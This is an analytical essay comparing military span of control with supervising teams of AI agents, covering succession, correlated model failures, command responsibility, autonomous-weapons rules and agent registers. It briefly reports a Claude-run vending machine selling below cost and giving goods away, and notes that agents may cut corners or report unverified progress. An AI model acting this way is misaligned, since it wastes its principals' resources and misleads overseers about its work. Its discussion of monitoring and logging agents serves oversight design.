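An organisation could give each new supervisor only two or three agents and add more as the supervisor improves. This is a reason for a narrow span, but it applies only to trainees and comes from the needs of the human in charge. Keeping spans narrow for training is also easier with agents than with soldiers, because the organisation can start a small team for each trainee and stop it afterwards.

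Agents also make training exercises easier to run. An instructor can give several trainees the same task and starting conditions, and hide a fault in one agent's work to see who finds it. Army exercises already let commanders practise without a war, but bringing a brigade to a training centre takes far more effort than restarting a few programs. Exercises with agents could teach people to direct agents and check their work, but they would be a poorer substitute for years of doing that work themselves.

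The US Army ran short of experienced leaders as it grew from 190,000 people in 1939 to 7.4 million in 1945. According to Kirkland, regular officers suddenly had far greater responsibilities than ever before and had to rely on relatively amateur subordinates. Most responded by centralising control and prescribing in detail what their units should do. Commanders who work this way generally have narrower spans, according to the Marine Corps manual. An organisation that removes its junior posts to save money may therefore end up with supervisors who can each direct only a few agents.

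## Replacing leaders who are killed or cut off

A fire team leader may have to take over a squad without warning, while still learning how to lead one. In the late 1960s the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), which did research for the US Army at George Washington University, produced a series of studies of the squad leader's job. In one of them, *Mission, Organization, and General Operation of the Rifle Squad and Platoon*, Brown and Kelly (1969) wrote that the senior fire team leader must be ready to take over the squad immediately if its leader becomes a casualty, finishes his combat tour or is absent for any other reason. They also told squad leaders to train at least two replacements for each key leader, for example by teaching both fire team leaders to lead the squad.

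### How a squad fills the gap

The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), a manual for infantry platoons and squads, extends this preparation down to the riflemen. A nine-man squad has a leader and two teams of four, each with a team leader, an automatic rifleman, a grenadier and a rifleman. If the squad leader is hit, a team leader takes over the squad, that team's automatic rifleman takes over the team, and the team's grenadier can take over the automatic weapon. One casualty may therefore give three other people new jobs. Under the *Infantry Platoon Tactical SOP*, a set of standing procedures, any member of a platoon may have to take command in combat.

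The successor already knows much of what the old leader knew. The Army expects everyone in the squad to understand the mission two levels up, so a rifleman should know what both the squad and the platoon are trying to achieve. In another HumRRO study, *Squad Formations, Battle Drill, and Elementary Fire and Maneuver*, Cleary, Thompson and colleagues (1969) wanted every man to know the positions and tasks of all the others in each formation. Positions went with duties, not particular people, so a new leader knew where to look for the grenadier even if the grenadier had changed. The squad also rehearsed standard reactions to enemy fire, which it could begin without lengthy orders.

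A leader with a wide span can still have a successor. Wheeler's 1936 description of the eight-man squad, which Hashim quotes, has no fire teams, but one man is named in advance to replace the leader. Fire teams provide two possible successors, both of whom have practised leading. The need for replacements is therefore mainly a reason to train deputies. It supports narrow spans only because an extra layer of leaders is a convenient source of deputies.

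Those deputies already lead teams, so when one of them takes over the squad, his team loses its leader. Hashim reports that the testers in the Army's 1961 trial thought a squad with two fire teams needed at least ten men and three non-commissioned officers to keep working as two teams.

### The arithmetic of spare leaders

Suppose a squad has a 0.2 probability of losing each leader during a fight, and losing one doesn't change the risk to the others. A squad with one leader and no successor ends up leaderless with probability 0.2. With a trained assistant who can take over, the squad is leaderless only if it loses both people, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With a squad leader and two team leaders who can each take over, the probability is 0.2³ = 0.008, or one fight in 125.

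Each additional leader divides the risk by five, but the improvement gets smaller. Adding an assistant lowers the risk by 0.16, while replacing that assistant with two team leaders lowers it by only another 0.032. A squad with more leaders also has to replace one more often. With three leaders, the probability of losing at least one is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, so somebody has to take over a leader's job in almost half of the squad's fights.

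The calculation depends on the losses being independent, which they often aren't. Three leaders conferring behind the same wall can all die from one shell. Even if they stay apart, a worse fight raises the risk to all of them. Suppose that in half of all fights each leader's risk is 0.4 and in the other half it is zero. The average risk is still 0.2, but the probability of losing all three is half of 0.4³, or 0.032, which is four times the 0.008 for independent losses.

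### CNA's simulated squads

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) studied squad losses with EINSTein, a computer simulation that represents each soldier separately. In *Ground Combat Study*, Taylor, Schmahl and Hashim (2000) began with two identical squads of twelve riflemen meeting on open ground. A soldier who fired at an enemy within range had a 0.1 probability of hitting him, and a squad began to retreat when it was down to six men. The researchers ran the fight forty times.

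On average the squads lost about 70 per cent of their men, far more than the 30 per cent attrition that the Infantry Rifle Unit Study had taken from the historical record. The results also varied widely. In roughly half of the runs, one squad wiped out the other, and in others both withdrew with some of their men. One squad lost an average of 9.3 men and the other 6.9, a difference due only to chance. This variation makes it more likely that a squad will lose several leaders in the same fight, although a squad with no survivors does not need a new leader.

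Taylor and colleagues then varied one squad from five to twenty men while keeping its opponent at twelve. Most of the change in losses came between nine and fifteen men. With fewer than nine, the squad was overwhelmed, and with more than fifteen it usually won easily. When the twelve defenders were behind a bank of earth, the attackers had to outnumber them by about 2.8 to one to finish with as large a share of their force as the defenders. That is close to the traditional rule that an attack on a prepared position needs three to one, which gives some reason to trust how the model handles numbers and cover.

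The model is less informative about fire teams. Two teams of six did no better in the open than one undivided squad of twelve. When one team went ahead of the other, each in turn faced twelve opponents with only six men. But the simulated soldiers could only hit or miss, so the teams could not use fire and manoeuvre, which is the main purpose of dividing a squad. The researchers also left the program's leader and communications settings unused, so a squad's behaviour didn't change when its leader died. The simulation therefore shows how having more soldiers preserves a squad's firepower, but it can't measure the value of spare leaders.

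### Restarting an agent

When AI agents replace the soldiers and their team leaders, most of this preparation becomes unnecessary. If an agent crashes, whoever runs the team can start another copy with the same instructions and let it read the record of the work so far. Nobody has to prepare a deputy among the agents, and the team doesn't need an extra layer to supply one.

The new copy can continue only from what is in the record. If the old agent saved its progress every hour, up to an hour of work may be lost. The record must also list any actions that affected the outside world. If an agent orders a spare part and crashes before noting the order, its replacement may order the part again. Saving a note before and after each such action lets the replacement check whether the order went through.

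Restarting an agent works well when the failure affected only that agent. It doesn't help when the data centre that runs all of the agents loses power, and if the model tends to misread an instruction, a fresh copy will probably misread it too.

Suppose three copies of a model can each do the same job, and each has a 0.2 probability of failing. If half of that risk comes from a cause shared by all three, they have a 0.1 probability of failing together, and each has a further 0.1 probability of failing independently. The probability of losing all three is then about 0.1 + 0.1³ = 0.101, more than twelve times the 0.2³ = 0.008 for fully independent failures. The sum slightly overstates the risk because both kinds of failure can happen at once.

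| Share of the 0.2 risk with a common cause | One copy | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| One tenth | 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.026 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.101 |
| All | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adding copies never reduces the risk of losing all of them below the risk they share. If half of each copy's risk is shared, a hundred copies would still all fail together about once in ten attempts. Even if only a tenth is shared, the risk of losing all three copies is more than three times what it would be if they failed independently.

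### How often models make the same mistakes

Using models from different developers can reduce the shared risk, because a fault in one is then less likely to affect the rest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models agreed more if they shared a developer or underlying architecture, but agreement was also substantially higher among the more accurate models. An organisation that picks the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

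In the test of legal knowledge reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

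The researchers blame the shared errors for the poor result of the vote, although weaker models outvoting the best one could also have contributed. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a supervisor would have needed some way other than the vote to recognise the right answer. This was one test on one country's law, so the figures may be quite different for other work.

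Someone choosing a backup model needs to know how often it would get the answer right when the first model fails. A measure of agreement that looks only at cases where both models were wrong leaves those successes out. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that includes them. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers for each question and any two models. The measure is the share of pairings with at least one wrong answer in which both models gave the same wrong answer. If 15 of the 25 pairings contain an error and both models give the same wrong answer in 6 of those, the result is 6/15, or 0.4.

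*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 8,000 runs by agents based on four models, provides the closest evidence on copies of a single model. Runs of the same model on the same question often took different steps, so copies don't always fail together. Answers were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time when a model's runs on a question followed no more than two different sequences of steps, but only 41 to 65 per cent of the time when they followed four or more.

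On the hardest questions, agreement no longer suggested that a model was right. Models were consistent on a hard question in 61 cases, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. The researchers judged about 70 per cent of these to be real cases of an agent settling on a wrong answer. This result is partly due to how they chose the hard questions, which were the ones the models mostly got wrong. They also measured agreement in the steps, not in the final answers. Still, a supervisor who restarts an agent and sees it do the same thing again has learned little about whether it was right.

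None of these studies measures the share of risk needed for the table above. Answering exam questions differs from running a task for hours, and none of the studies counts crashes or network failures. Still, their results make a share of zero implausible for copies of one model and risky to assume for different models.

The problem becomes more serious when AI systems lead human soldiers. An army could restart a single failed leader in moments, but a fault in the model might leave every squad without a leader on the same day. The soldiers would still need human deputies who had practised taking over.

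### Losing the human supervisor

The supervisor of a team of agents can still fall ill, resign, finish a shift, lose the connection or, near a battlefield, be killed. In a squad, the successor has been in the same fight and seen most of what happened. A team of agents may include no other person, so the successor has to come from outside and find out what every agent is doing.

Brown and Kelly's instructions for a squad leader taking command show how much a new leader has to learn. He had to establish who his men were, what they could do and how they were organised. He also had to check their weapons, equipment and supplies, and make particular men responsible for each item. Someone taking over a team of agents needs to know what each agent is working on, how far it has got, which systems it can change and what it is waiting for.

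Handover time has a fixed part and a part that grows with the span. Suppose the successor needs ten minutes to learn the aim and rules of the whole operation and five minutes for each agent. Taking over four agents would require 30 minutes, and eight would require 50. If good written records cut the time for each agent to two minutes, the totals fall to 18 and 26 minutes. These figures are assumptions, but the pattern should hold for most teams. Records save more time on a large team, but they can't remove the growth entirely because the successor still has to read them. The time grows faster if the agents depend on one another's work.

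Whether this limits the span depends on how long the agents can wait. If they can safely go 30 minutes without attention, the successor in this example could take over four agents without records or ten with records. Any delay in noticing the supervisor's absence reduces both numbers. But most agents can stop, and a standing instruction to finish the current step, save a record and wait would serve the same purpose as a squad's rehearsed reactions. The successor could then take as long as necessary. Soldiers under fire can't wait like this, and neither can agents defending a network during an attack.

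The quality of the records matters as much as their length. A successor won't know which agents have cut corners, so the records should separate what the supervisor has verified from what the agents have only reported. They should also include the supervisor's reasons for important decisions, since the agents may never have known them. If copies of one model write all the summaries, they may leave out the same kind of fact, so the supervisor should write at least the main points.

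An organisation can shorten the handover further by having supervisors follow each other's teams, but then it must leave them room to take on more agents. Suppose that one person can direct at most ten agents and that five supervisors direct eight each. If one supervisor is lost, the other four can take on two more agents each. If they had started with ten each, none of them could have taken on any of the lost supervisor's agents. With only two supervisors, each could direct no more than five agents in normal times. The need to replace leaders is therefore still a reason for narrower spans, though the human supervisors now have to hold the spare capacity.

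A supervisor who was only cut off may reconnect after someone else has taken over, and the agents could then receive contradictory orders from two people. The simplest rule is that the successor stays in charge until explicitly handing the team back, and that the time of each change of command is recorded.

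## Accountability for what subordinates do

When one supervisor takes over a team from another, the time of the change matters because somebody has to answer for what the agents did before and after it. Armies use the chain of command to settle who that is. But officers, lawyers and emergency services use "accountability" in at least three senses, and a narrow span helps with each in a different way.

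### Results, liability and whereabouts

Accountability often means answering to a superior for results. If a squad fails to take a bridge, the platoon leader expects the squad leader to explain why. A platoon leader with only four squads has time to find out whether the squad leader planned badly or was unlucky. However, clear assignments can make much of this investigation unnecessary. A sales manager can compare twenty salespeople if each has a separate territory.

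Accountability can also mean legal liability for wrongdoing. A leader with few subordinates is more likely to notice that one of them is mistreating prisoners, and to notice in time to stop it.

Incident commanders, who direct the response to fires, floods and accidents, often use "accountability" more literally, to mean knowing where every subordinate is. The National Incident Management System, the US government's 2017 framework, lists span of control among its principles of accountability, next to checking people in and out. Fire crews hold roll calls because a commander who loses track of a firefighter may not realise that anyone needs rescuing.

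Suppose it takes ten seconds to confirm one person by radio. One leader calling sixty-four people would need 640 seconds. With spans of eight, eight leaders check their own people at the same time, which takes 80 seconds, and then report to the commander in another 80, for a total of 160 seconds. Spans of four need three rounds of 40 seconds, or 120 seconds. Most of the saving comes from having any intermediate leaders at all, and halving the span from eight to four saves only 40 seconds more.

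### Delegating authority but not responsibility

AR 600-20, the US Army's regulation on command policy, makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. They can delegate authority to subordinates, who then answer for how they use it, but the commander remains responsible as well. For example, if a squad leader orders his men to fire on the wrong house, his platoon leader may also have to explain it.

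A battalion commander answers for about 700 people whether six officers report to him or twelve, which weakens the connection between accountability and span. A narrower span adds junior leaders who know their own soldiers well, but it also adds layers, and someone in each extra layer can tone down or suppress bad news.

### Command responsibility

A commander's criminal liability is narrower than this general responsibility. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders liable for their forces' crimes under these conditions:

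- The forces were under the commander's effective control, and the crimes resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly.
- The commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known that the forces were committing them or about to commit them.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation.

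Effective control depends on what commanders can do, not on their titles. In the Čelebići case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined it as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes.

What counts as a reasonable measure also depends on the commander's situation. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murder, rape and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges overturned the conviction in 2018 by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not given enough weight to the difficulties of commanding troops remotely in another country. A supervisor who can stop any agent over a network would find it harder to use distance as an excuse.

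Article 28 sets no maximum number of subordinates. A court might still count it against commanders if they took on more troops than they could watch, or appointed too few leaders to watch them.

The soldier who commits the crime is liable as well. Under Article 33, a soldier can plead superior orders only if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is also clearly unlawful, and a soldier must refuse it.

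### What changes when the subordinates are AI agents

Nobody can try or imprison an AI agent, so the subordinate's share of liability disappears. This could also make the supervisor harder to prosecute. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to crimes committed by a commander's forces, but the International Criminal Court tries only human beings, and most of its crimes require intent and knowledge. If software cannot commit a crime, the commander may have no crime to answer for under Article 28. Prosecutors might then have to show that the supervisor committed the crime personally, for example by starting the agents while knowing that they would attack civilians.

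Outside war, the organisation usually pays for the damage. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The supervisor may still be dismissed or sued for negligence, and the organisation still needs somebody who knows what its agents are doing. So the duty to know remains even where command responsibility in the strict sense does not apply.

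Replacing soldiers with AI agents also removes people who might refuse a bad order. Suppose each of eight soldiers has a 0.3 probability of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others. The probability that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. Developers can train models to refuse harmful instructions, but if eight copies of one model also had a 0.3 probability of refusing and always refused or complied together, the probability of any refusal would be only 0.3. A narrower span would not solve this problem, because the danger comes from the supervisor's own order. Requiring a second person to approve the most serious orders would be a better safeguard.

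The reversed test, in which an AI system leads human soldiers, gives a different result. The soldiers remain liable for their own crimes and must still refuse manifestly unlawful orders, but the leader's share of liability disappears unless it passes to the officer who put the system in charge.

### Should a supervisor who answers for everything have fewer agents?

The threat of prison gives a soldier a reason to behave when his leader isn't watching, but it doesn't deter an agent. The supervisor has to check on each agent instead, and the time this takes is a reason for a narrower span. A narrower span is also fairer if one person takes all the blame, because that person should not have more agents than he or she can keep track of.

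The usual reply is that a supervisor can more easily know what agents have done than what soldiers have done. A squad leader can't see what happens inside a house after two of his men go in, but software can record every file an agent opens and every command it runs. The supervisor can search this record for a particular kind of act instead of depending on witnesses who may be protecting a friend.

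A record of agents' actions is useful only if someone examines it. If each of ten agents logs 500 actions a day and the supervisor needs ten seconds to read each entry, reading all 5,000 would take almost fourteen hours. Another model could pick out the suspicious entries, but the supervisor would then depend on that model's judgement, which might share the agents' faults.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and warns against treating an operator's presence as proof of oversight. Agents that adapt and delegate work to other agents make it harder for the operator to understand the system and leave less time to intervene. This warning rests on reasoning, because the review did not test how well people supervise such systems.

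Complete logs can also increase the supervisor's liability. If the log contained a warning, it is easier to argue that a military commander should have known. Article 28 is more lenient towards civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Failing to read one line among 5,000 might not meet that standard.

A supervisor can also make some acts impossible for an agent, which no squad leader can do with soldiers. An agent without access to the payment system cannot send money. Ten agents that can only read files may therefore need less watching than one agent that can make payments. Legal liability is still a reason for a limit, but the limit should apply to the number of consequential actions one supervisor has to answer for, and the number of agents is a poor measure of that.

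### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Even with careful supervision, there may be some harms for which nobody is to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled their wish to surrender, and asked who could fairly be held responsible.

Sparrow considered whether the designers, the commander or the machine itself could fairly be held responsible for the deaths. The designers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose a wrong target, and they could not predict the choices of a system that learns. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the decisions. Sparrow also ruled out the machine, because he thought only something that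 can suffer can be punished. He held that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

One strong reply is that commanders can be at fault for deciding to deploy a weapon they don't understand. They can't fully predict soldiers either, and Article 28 punishes them for failing to exercise control, not for committing the crime themselves. This reply works well for a careless commander but doesn't cover one who took every reasonable precaution. When soldiers commit a crime despite such precautions, the soldiers are still to blame, but when a machine causes the harm, there may be nobody to blame.

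Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That would give the person a strong reason to be careful and the victims someone to hold to account. It is less clear that the person would deserve the blame, since volunteering for punishment does not make an innocent person guilty.

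*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) questions the demand that someone always be to blame. Engineers build bridges to a standard that leaves a small risk of collapse, and people accept that some failures will be nobody's fault. On this view, an army could use autonomous weapons that kept the risk to civilians tolerably low. People would be to blame if they set the standard badly or used weapons that didn't meet it. This is the most convincing reply, though it depends on measuring the risk, which is hard for a system that behaves differently in battle than in tests.

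A narrow span can reduce the gap but not close it. Supervisors with fewer agents can know more about each one and prevent more harm, so fewer harms occur despite reasonable care. But even a single agent can do something nobody could have foreseen.

### Rules for autonomous weapons in 2026

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive sets no maximum number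 of weapons per person.

In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department, now renamed the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether it has been replaced. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads at every level of command accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy when they use AI. That accountability does not ensure that each of them can keep track of every system below them.

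*Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. It is usually clear who made that decision. The analysis calls for the directive's definition to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones as well as the drones themselves. With that software, one person could become accountable for hundreds of weapons.

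US targeting doctrine may be moving in that direction. According to a Bloomberg report carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 describes a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The shift matters for accountability because a person who only monitors may not know about an attack beforehand and has to notice a mistake in time to stop it.

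No treaty specifically regulates these weapons yet. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate one. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), government experts now have two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

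The talks have therefore produced no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. The International Committee of the Red Cross came closest in 2021, when it recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of use so that people could exercise judgement over each attack, but it gave no figure.

### Rules and proposals for civilian agents

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. For high-risk systems, it will require organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not limit how many systems one person can oversee. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as live face recognition, before anyone acts on it.

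Many AI agents may fall outside these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, and that the duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 or August 2028. It also describes a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is split between the company that trains a model, the company that builds an agent from it and the organisation that uses the agent.

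One example is a vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later added a second agent as "CEO", and results improved at Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The second agent added a layer of management, but not another person who could answer for the losses.

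Under Pentagon guidance in force since September 2026, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes for them, and a human must approve AI changes to code critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, which describes these requirements, mentions no limit on the number of AI systems per developer.

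*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) addresses span of control directly. It proposes registering every AI agent, including each copy, to an identified legal person. Software would check each proposed action against rules the person had approved in advance, then allow it, refuse it, forward it or escalate it to the person. Only escalated actions would need the person's attention. If too many were escalated, the software would reduce what the agents could do or require a second approver.

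The proposal also covers agents that start other agents. Common law generally forbids an agent, meaning someone authorized to act for another person, from delegating that authority without the person's consent. AI agents are not agents in this legal sense, but Blycha and colleagues think the reason for the rule may apply even more strongly to them, because software can create new agents faster than anyone can review them. Under their scheme, an AI agent could start others only if its rules allowed it, and could not give them more authority than it had. Revoking its authority would also end theirs.

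Blycha and colleagues argue that a human manager can keep track of only so many reporting lines, whereas under their scheme the person needs just one, to the agent that coordinates the rest. In military terms, this is a span of control of one, with an AI deputy in charge of the other agents. The person has fewer direct reports but still answers for all of the agents. Blycha and colleagues accept that a growing team can produce escalations faster than one person can review them, and that their system cannot ensure that the person reads a request before approving it. They have not yet run the simulations meant to measure how much harm the safeguards prevent.

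They give no universal limit on agents per person. Each organisation would set how many copies an agent may start, subject to any legal minimum requirements. They leave open whether people should be strictly liable for their agents, meaning liable even when not at fault. Under strict liability, what a supervisor knew would matter less in court, but the supervisor would still want to know enough to prevent the harm.

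### A roll call for agents

For AI agents, knowing where every subordinate is means knowing which agents are running, what they can access and who is accountable for them. A register can hold this information.

| What a roll call establishes | What the register records for each agent |
|---|---|
| Who is present | A unique identifier, the model and its version |
| Who sent them | The person or agent that started it |
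| Who leads them | One named human supervisor |
| What they are doing | The task and its current state |
| Where they can go | The systems and data it can read or change, and any spending limit |
| When they are due back | The time at which its permission expires |
| How to recall them | The command that stops it and the access rights to revoke |

The expiry time stops agents from running after everyone has forgotten them. Richard and colleagues similarly recommend that whole systems have a named owner for any risk that testing could not rule out and a set point at which approval to use the system lapses.

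A register that people fill in by hand will soon be out of date, especially if agents can start others. The software that starts agents should therefore not start one without an entry, and should add entries for any assistants it creates. It should also regularly compare the register with the programs running and the access rights in use. An agent that someone starts on a separate computer may still be missing from the register, but it can do less damage if other systems block unregistered agents.

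With a complete register of agents, the need to count subordinates is no longer a reason for a narrow span. A computer can list sixty-four agents almost as quickly as four, so intermediate leaders don't need to count them. The register also shows how many agents each supervisor has and what those agents are allowed to do, which an organisation needs to know before it can judge whether a supervisor has too many.

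## Coordination between subordinates

A register can show what each agent is doing, but the supervisor also has to know how one agent's work affects another's. Infantry leaders face the same problem during fire and manoeuvre, when the men who move depend on those who shoot. V. A. Graicunas, the consultant whom Bulen blamed for the usual military span, tried in 1933 to calculate how much these connections add to a leader's load. His paper later became a chapter of *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937).

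### Graicunas's count

Graicunas thought that supervisors underestimate their load because they count only the people who report to them. In his example, Tom supervises Dick and Harry. Tom can speak to each man alone, which makes two direct relationships. He can also speak to Dick with Harry present, or to Harry with Dick present, which adds two group relationships because each man may behave differently in the other's company. Dick also has an opinion of Harry, and Harry of Dick, and Tom has to remember both if he wants them to work together in his absence. Graicunas called these cross relationships, and they bring the total for two subordinates to six.

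With n subordinates there are n direct relationships. There are also n(n − 1) cross relationships, because each subordinate has an opinion of every other. For the group relationships, Graicunas counted every combination of colleagues who might be present when the supervisor meets each subordinate. The other n − 1 subordinates form 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, including the one in which nobody else is present. Excluding that one leaves n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) group relationships. The total for all three types is n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1).

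| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 1,016 | 1,080 |

Going from four subordinates to five increases the number of people by a quarter but more than doubles the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates and "most probably, only four", so Rogers was wrong to write that Graicunas recommended no number.

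The recommendation doesn't follow from the formula. Graicunas assumed, without giving evidence, that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. His second table counts each pair and each group only once, which gives 41 relationships for five subordinates instead of 100. He preferred the larger count because he couldn't say how much weight to give each kind of relationship and thought it safest to include everything.

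### Objections and Urwick's condition

Rogers objected that the formula ignores how often each relationship matters and how much trouble it causes. A supervisor of five people may never meet with a particular trio, while two people who can't stand each other may take up more of the supervisor's time than everyone else combined.

The Army's squad trials give another reason to doubt that Graicunas's total measures a leader's load. Leaders in the trials usually began to have trouble between five and eight subordinates. If the total measured their load, a leader who could manage eight men would need almost eleven times the capacity of one who could manage only five, and leaders and conditions probably don't vary that much.

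Graicunas conceded that cross and group relationships matter much less when subordinates' work is unconnected. He thought this explained why Hamilton allowed larger groups at the bottom of an organisation. His example was a British infantry division in the First World War, whose general had six direct subordinates. Three of them commanded brigades that had no regular cross relationships. The example is more convincing for a quiet sector than for a battle, where one brigade's retreat can expose its neighbour's flank.

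The retailer Sears is a clearer example. After the Second World War, it put 13 regional vice-presidents directly under its president. Rogers reports that each had full authority in his territory over everything except purchasing. The formula gives 53,404 relationships for 13 subordinates, but few of them are likely to have concerned the president, because a decision about shops in one region rarely affected another.

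Urwick's limit of five or six subordinates applied only to interlocking work, so it does not cover supervisors whose subordinates have separate tasks.

### Counting relationships between agents

Graicunas counted 100 relationships for a superior with five subordinates. If the subordinates are AI agents working on separate tasks, only the five direct relationships remain, because the agents don't resent one another or become shy in a meeting.

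Many of the relationships between subordinates return when the agents share files, messages or a goal. An agent that renames a column in a shared spreadsheet can break a program that another agent is writing. An agent can also behave differently when it works with others, because their messages become part of its input. Both effects come from the work rather than from personality, so the number of relationships depends on how the supervisor divides the work.

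A simple count adds the number of agents to the number of pairs in which one agent's work directly affects the other's. In a chain of n agents, where each passes its results to the next, there are n − 1 such pairs. If every agent's work directly affects every other's, there are n(n − 1)/2.

| Agents | Separate tasks | Chain | Every pair interlocks | Graicunas's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
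| 5 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 100 |
| 8 | 8 | 15 | 36 | 1,080 |
| 16 | 16 | 31 | 136 | 524,528 |

This count leaves out larger groups. Some problems involve the whole team, such as a shared budget that no agent exceeds alone but all of them exceed together. But this gives the supervisor only one more thing to check, rather than one for every possible combination of agents.

*Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), a paper on robot teams, notes that a single manager of a large, varied team has to track every worker and which tasks must be finished before others can start, and that team size alone doesn't fully measure these demands.

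In the reversed test, where an AI system leads human soldiers, the tasks are still connected and the soldiers still have opinions of one another. Interlocking work is therefore a reason to limit the span of control whether the subordinates are people or AI agents, while the part of Graicunas's count that comes from personal relationships applies only to people.

### Messages in teams of coding agents

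*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) recorded which of these relationships agents use. In 1,902 runs, teams of up to sixteen agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote small Python programs. In one task, each agent received part of a specification and the team had to piece it together. In the other, each agent was responsible for one or more steps in a chain of calculations.

Two agents counted as partners if either had sent the other at least two messages. In teams of eight, the average agent had 5.5 partners out of a possible seven when the team shared a specification, but 3.0 in the chain. In a chain of sixteen agents, the average was 0.28 out of fifteen, because the agents had mostly switched to files and to messages addressed to the whole team.

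The total number of messages at first grew roughly with the square of the team's size, as Graicunas's cross relationships do. But much of the growth came from early introductions, and it didn't continue indefinitely. In the longest chain, runs averaged 47 messages with either eight or sixteen agents.

Adding more agents than the work needed made things worse. The specification had four parts, so when teams of eight divided it up, four agents in each team had no part. Those four sent 62 per cent of the messages because they had to ask the others for everything.

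The best way to communicate also depended on the task. Requiring teams of eight to coordinate through shared files reduced the agents' output by about 42 per cent on the shared-specification task, because one file replaced many messages. The same rule increased output by about 10 per cent on the chain task, where files already carried most of the information. Telling one agent that it was the coordinator had no reliable effect on success, and the other agents didn't direct their messages to it. The researchers did not test a coordinator through which all messages had to pass.

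The most useful result for a supervisor came from an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight failed all ten. One step required passing the tax on unrounded, and the next required rounding every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and could reconcile them. In the teams of eight, two agents each knew half of the rule, and they discussed rounding in every run without settling it.

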